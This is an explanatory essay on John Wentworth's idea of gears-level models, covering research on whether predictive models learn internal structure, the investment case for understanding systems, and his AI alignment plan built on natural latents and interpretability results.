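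A model trained to predict a system's behavior may not learn the system's internals, even when the data and some reasonable assumptions are enough to determine them. Gravity is a good test because Newton worked out his law largely from orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted new ones almost perfectly. They then trained it further, on a small number of examples, to output the force on a planet, and searched for a simple formula that described its answers.

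The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law, and they differed between samples of solar systems. The same search recovered the law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses and positions. The researchers also found that networks trained on moves in the board game Othello tended to treat different positions alike if the same next moves were legal, which is all that predicting the next move requires.

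This supports Wentworth's view that accurate prediction is weak evidence of gears. It doesn't show that the law can't be inferred from orbits, since Newton did so with the help of strong assumptions, such as that one rule covers every planet. The method is also indirect because it tests how a network generalizes after further training. A network might represent forces internally without using them in the new task.

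### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Two theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), considered an agent whose payoff depends on its decision and on an environment that the decision doesn't affect. Someone changes parts of the environment and tells the agent what changed. If the agent still chooses well across a large enough set of changes, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. If the agent chooses perfectly, the model is exact. To reconstruct it, the observer gradually blends one change into another and notes the point where the agent switches decisions. The two decisions have equal payoffs there, which gives an equation for an unknown probability.

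In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with an unknown probability. The agent can choose one of two goals: the lamp lights more than r times in 100 presses, or it lights at most r times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so if it switches from the first goal to the second when r reaches about 70, the probability must be about 0.7. Repeating this for each situation and action gives a model of how the environment responds. The model's guaranteed accuracy improves as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not contain such a model.

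Neither theorem contradicts Wentworth. The 2024 theorem relies on much richer data than he had in mind, like a record of how a well-informed engineer adjusted as each gear in turn was hit with a hammer. The contest data come from a single unbroken box. The 2024 theorem also supports his larger argument, because in its setting an agent can't cope with enough changes to the system unless its choices encode a causal model.

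The 2025 result doesn't require anyone to break the environment, but it recovers less, only the probabilities of moving between states the agent can observe. Studying an agent that had mastered the crank therefore wouldn't reveal whether the box holds three gears or five.

Both results also concern the environment's internals, not the agent's. The agent "contains" a model in the sense that someone could calculate one from its choices. Two agents that always make the same choices could store that information quite differently, and finding out how would require examining their internals.

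### Do statistics and machine learning neglect internals?

Wentworth accused statistics, machine learning and neighboring fields of a "myopic focus on predicting future data". He explained that behavior can't fully determine a system's gears, so it's hard to prove that a method will converge on the right ones or to test whether it has. Predictions, by contrast, are easy to score. He expected every field with this focus to eventually face its own version of the Lucas critique.

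That is a fair account of prediction contests but not of statistics. The statistician Leo Breiman made almost the opposite complaint in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He estimated that 98 percent of statisticians began by assuming a model of how nature had produced the data, and he wanted more of them to judge models by their predictions. Many of the assumed models were generic equations, such as linear regression, that Wentworth would probably not count as gears, but statisticians did care about mechanism. Statistics also has convergence theorems about causal structure. Given enough data, some methods provably find the right set of equivalent causal diagrams, provided there are no hidden common causes and no effects that exactly cancel out.

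The charge had more force against machine learning in 2019, though Wentworth qualified it even then. When a reader pointed to new work on learning causal models, he replied that the latest probabilistic programming languages, which let people write a model as a program with random steps, were a major advance for learning causal structure. Vafa, Richens and their colleagues also work in machine learning, and they directly study what good prediction or performance implies about internal models. Jaynes needed only standard statistics to study Wolf's die, and his model had gears because he took his hypotheses from the way people make dice.

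## When looking inside is worth the cost, and Wentworth's alignment plan

Jaynes had to know how craftsmen made dice before he could explain Wolf's counts, and learning that sort of thing takes time. In a companion post later in 2019, *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, Wentworth argued that understanding a system usually takes more effort at first than using a black-box method, but makes up for the extra effort later because the understanding can be reused.

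His opening example is a maze. Most people solve a maze by trying a path, continuing while it seems to approach the exit and backing up at dead ends. This works on most mazes without knowledge of the particular maze. Alternatively, someone could look for a chain of connected walls that divides the maze in two and has a single opening. Any route between the halves must pass through the opening, so the search splits into two shorter ones. If the start and exit are in the same half, the shortest path never leaves it. Finding the chain could easily take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worth doing for one trip. But the walls stay the same when the start and exit change, so knowing the chain makes every later search easier.

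Suppose it takes F hours to build a model, and each new problem then takes g hours with the model or b hours without it. After n problems the totals are F + gn and bn, which are equal when

n = F/(b − g)

If F = 40, b = 6 and g = 1, the model breaks even at eight problems, when both approaches have taken 48 hours.

Wentworth also called gears-level work risky. If the 40 hours of work have only an even chance of producing a usable model, the break-even point doubles to 16 problems. The model also has to last. If the system's parts change after every five problems, as consumers' habits might when tax policy changes, each new model takes 45 hours over its lifetime and saves only 30.

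The number of problems depends partly on how often conditions change. Wentworth imagined a company that refinances car loans and wants more customers. It could test hundreds of combinations of ads and web pages, but it would have to start again whenever it moved to a new advertising channel. It could instead study credit records and learn, for example, that subprime borrowers usually either go bankrupt or greatly improve their credit scores within two years, which would help on any channel. He thought a startup with six months of money left should run the tests, while a thousand-year-old vampire should care only about lasting knowledge. He said gears-level insights tend to be permanent, but that is too strong even for this example, because a new bankruptcy law could change what subprime borrowers do.

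### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Wentworth's evidence that people can optimize a system without understanding it was a wheel experiment that a team in Lille published in 2019. Kaj later used the same wheel in the comments. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible settings. It rolled one meter down a sloping track. Weights close to the axle let it spin up faster, and placing its center of mass off the axle could give it a better start.

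French students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and speeds. The students then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. On their last attempt, the first students in the chains averaged 123.6 meters per hour and the fifth averaged 145.7, close to the maximum of about 154. On the prediction test, the first students averaged 4.60 out of ten and the fifth averaged 4.47.

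In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, but speeds rose no faster. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 got one about the distance of the weights from the axle, 17 got one about the center of mass, and only six got both. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better than students with no theory did, but understood the other factor worse. The researchers thought this was probably because the theory had kept them from trying settings that would have revealed the other factor. So an incomplete gears-level model can narrow the search, a drawback that Wentworth's post doesn't mention.

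Later experiments challenged the finding about understanding. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the task with 90 people in Gothenburg for *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. Speeds rose again, but the written theories improved too, by about 0.4 points per step on a four-point scale over the first four people in each chain. People with better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test didn't correlate with speed or the quality of the theories, and the researchers concluded that the test was flawed because it asked people who had practiced building wheels to compare them instead. A team in Lyon also reported in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that understanding increased as the wheels improved.

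In Gothenburg, though, everyone after the first person in a chain could read the previous person's theory, so some of the improvement may have been copying. Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than Wentworth's: people can optimize the wheel without a correct theory but may pick up some understanding as they do. Wentworth predicted that people would learn more if they had to find good settings quickly for many different wheels and ramps. The Lille and Gothenburg participants had only one wheel and one ramp, which gave them little reason to develop a theory.

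### Manioc

Black-box knowledge can be valuable even when nobody can explain it. Manioc is a calorie-rich root that contains cyanide. Indigenous South Americans developed slow, elaborate ways of preparing it that removed the poison, although they didn't know the chemistry. When the Portuguese took the plant to Africa, they left out the steps that seemed pointless. People who ate too much of it over the years became ill, and the illness was hard to trace to the food.

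Wentworth called this a cautionary tale about discarding knowledge just because it has no gears. The traditional method was the product of perhaps hundreds of years of trial and error, and anyone who inherited it benefited without repeating that work. The gears-level model was much harder to get, since many people had to get sick before anyone knew that something was missing. Now that scientists know about the cyanide, they can test a new recipe, check a particular dish or breed a safer plant. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* similarly concludes from the case that copying a technique works while the situation stays the same, but adapting it often requires knowing why it worked.

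### Objections to the investment argument

Wentworth wrote that black-box methods only test what we think to test. A commenter replied that genetic algorithms, which repeatedly mutate and select candidate designs, can be quite creative. Wentworth agreed that such a method may find surprising values for the variables it can already adjust, but said it can't discover a variable that nobody had noticed.

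The commenter then gave the example of the numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. A black-box program could check whether a number is on the list, while a gears-level program would check whether it has any divisors other than 1 and itself. A computer might find the second program by trying every short program, with no knowledge of the subject. Wentworth answered that a preference for short programs is itself prior information, and that it sometimes lets a black-box search find a gears-level model. He called finding such methods one of the core problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. This is a substantial concession, because gears-level models could become much easier to build if machines learn to find them.

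Another objection was that black-box heuristics are also investments, since someone who knows many of them can work across many fields. Wentworth distinguished a method from its results. Learning how to run A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on real users, is an investment that remains useful for years, but the result of any one test loses its value quickly.

The most practical challenge came from mr-hire in *When Gears Go Wrong*, a short talk to other LessWrong writers. mr-hire recommended learning gears only in your main field and for your most important current problems. Elsewhere, mr-hire thought it was enough to know what kind of problem a model takes and what kind of solution it gives, and to find an expert when you need one. This was supposed to give 80 percent of the benefit for 20 percent of the effort.

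Those figures are a rule of thumb, but they make a large difference in the earlier calculation. The shortcut, a partial model, would take 8 hours to build instead of 40 and save 4 hours per problem instead of 5. It would break even after two problems instead of eight, and the full model wouldn't save more time overall until after 32 problems.

Two audience members objected. Ben Pace suggested that gears get easier to learn as you learn more of them, because a few core ideas carry over between fields. Wentworth had made a similar point in the comments on his own post, calling learning to build gears-level models an investment that makes later ones easier to build. Phil Hazelden doubted that someone who knew only a field's inputs and outputs could tell whether it would help with a given problem. mr-hire granted that deeper knowledge has more applications but still thought the rule held in general.

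### The alignment plan

Wentworth's plan for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, is a very large investment of this kind. In *The Plan*, from December 2021, he proposed first resolving basic confusions about what agents, goals and abstractions are, then building an AI that learns human values and acts on them. He gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time, and his median guess was that AGI was 10 to 15 years away.

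Wentworth applied the gears argument to modularity, the tendency of trained networks to divide into parts that interact only weakly. Researchers could train many networks of different designs, measure the modularity of each and fit a curve to the results. He expected the curve to work well until someone built a network far outside the range of the data. If researchers knew why modularity arises, they could check which steps of the explanation still applied to the new network. He thought such an explanation would look roughly like a mathematical proof, with conditions that researchers could change without starting again.

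The case for the whole plan depends on four premises:

1. The AI systems that matter most will differ from those that researchers can test today.
2. Measures tuned on present systems will stop working on the later ones.
3. An understanding of why the systems behave as they do will carry over.
4. Researchers can reach that understanding in time.

The 2023 version of *The Plan* supports the claim about measures with an argument about approximation. Suppose a score is never more than ε away from what people want. The system with the highest score is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen system by ε and underrate the best one by ε. A measure therefore does little harm if its error is small everywhere. The danger is a measure that fails completely in some region, like the Soviet target for the number of nails, which in the usual story led a factory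 to make huge numbers of useless tacks.

The claim that understanding will carry over to new networks holds only if the theory describes parts that those networks share. The Lucas critique exposed the same weakness in economics. Wentworth was aware of this problem and warned in 2023 that researchers have to discover the divisions that already exist in a network, rather than simply choose units such as neurons or directions in its internal activity.

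### Natural abstraction and natural latents

He hoped to find those divisions through low-dimensional summaries, like the rotation speed in *Anatomy of a Gear*. For example, gas molecules in a box collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their motion grows quickly. Soon, only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help an observer predict the gas. This is a fact about the gas, so it should hold whether the observer is a human, an alien or an AI. *Natural Abstraction*, a LessWrong reference page, gives the general hypothesis that most systems have such summaries, that people's ordinary concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

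Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave conditions under which two minds must share a summary. Take two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, with detailed states X₁ and X₂. A summary Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ), so the chunks are independent once Λ is known
- redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so either chunk alone is enough to work out Λ

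Temperature meets both, at least approximately. *Anatomy of a Gear* had relied on mediation, and redundancy is the new requirement.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the chunks but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Bob's variable must then account for everything the chunks have in common. If Alice's variable is temperature, which can be worked out from either chunk, Bob's variable must determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that Alice's variable is certain to be a function of Bob's only if it can be worked out from each chunk alone, which is redundancy. This is because Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation.

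The result limits how far two models with the same predictions can differ inside, but it doesn't fully determine their internal structure. If the crank and wheel are the two observables, every model that satisfies mediation must contain the rotation speed, though Alice and Bob can still disagree about the number of gears. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same observables, and some systems have no natural latent.

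In the update *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell called natural latents a major foothold and said they were looking for the next one. The theory of natural latents indicated which information a high-level description should contain, but not how to represent it or what laws it follows. They understood even less about how a trained network stores the structure of its environment, and described that area as wide open. They still aimed to find a good target among an AI's own concepts and direct the AI's planning toward it, which they call retargeting the search.

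### A test on language models

The premise about understanding can now be partly tested, because researchers have worked out how language models solve a few simple tasks. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether this knowledge helps predict when a model will answer correctly under new conditions. They used five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and changed each in two ways that should not have mattered.

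In one task, the model judges whether an item's price lies between two bounds. When the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, the model's accuracy fell from 96 to 91 percent. They compared several ways of telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The simplest uses the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its output. The second is a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity without using any knowledge of what that activity does. The third, counterfactual simulation, starts from a known mechanism. The researchers copy an intermediate result from the new question into the network's processing of a familiar one and check whether the output changes as the mechanism implies.

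The table gives the chance that each method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Method | Dollar prices | Lira prices |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the last word of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

This is the pattern Wentworth would expect. The probe was the best of the three on familiar questions but nearly useless on the new ones, while the method based on the mechanism got only slightly worse. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten altered tests, and its average score was 13.84 percent above those of earlier methods. However, the changes were distribution shifts, and the network stayed the same. Huang and colleagues also reported that the causal methods did not beat confidence on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They thought the likely reason was that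 the mechanisms involved were poorly understood.

Looking inside helped less in *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision rules, then had an AI agent predict each model's decisions from ten examples and the output of one interpretability tool. When a model gave no explanation or a false one, the best tools, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each input, added three to five percentage points of accuracy. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which break a network's activity into parts, gave no reliable benefit. The researchers found that most of the tools mainly reflected what was in the input, not what drove the decision. Access to a model's internals is therefore not enough, though this experiment tested predictions on new examples rather than under changed conditions.

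### Pace, values and iteration

In 2021, Wentworth expected alignment research to have a workable general framework in about five years, around the end of 2026. The 2025 update doesn't describe a field that close to having one. In 2024, he and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track, and a commenter on the 2025 update saw little sign of that increase. Another commenter doubted that any single theory of concepts was within reach, and compared the search for one to looking for the formula for a strong economy.

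The plan also works only if the concepts an AI learns include human values or something that points to them. The first of these commenters thought that "love", "humor" and probably "consciousness" may be natural concepts only for minds built like ours. The gas example doesn't answer this, because chaos explains why every observer would describe a gas by its energy, but nothing similar explains why they would all arrive at human values by observing people. The second commenter objected that values are spread messily through a mind, so no small edit could replace them. A third replied that people can plan quite well for goals they don't have, which suggests that the machinery for planning can be used for new goals. The second commenter accepted this for ten minutes of work on a math problem but not for a lifetime's goals.

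Researchers disagree about whether they can improve alignment by trial and error before they have a theory. Wentworth argued in 2021 that they can't yet recognize an improvement, and that extending a glider's range will never get it to the moon. He has given roughly a 10 percent chance that ordinary training, plus fixing problems as they appear, will be enough. He still wanted experiments that test the theory, and pointed out that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors.

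Critics of the natural-abstraction work replied in 2023 that empirical research was already making progress on whether different networks learn the same concepts, while Wentworth's theory seemed hardly closer to a major test than it had been two years earlier. He answered that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, and that for the unsettled details, it is hard to know what an experiment is measuring. The language-model results partly support the critics, because Huang and colleagues used mechanisms that other researchers had found one task at a time, without a general theory of abstraction. But those tasks were mostly small and well-defined, and the method's advantage disappeared on the exam, where researchers had found at most a fragment of the mechanism.
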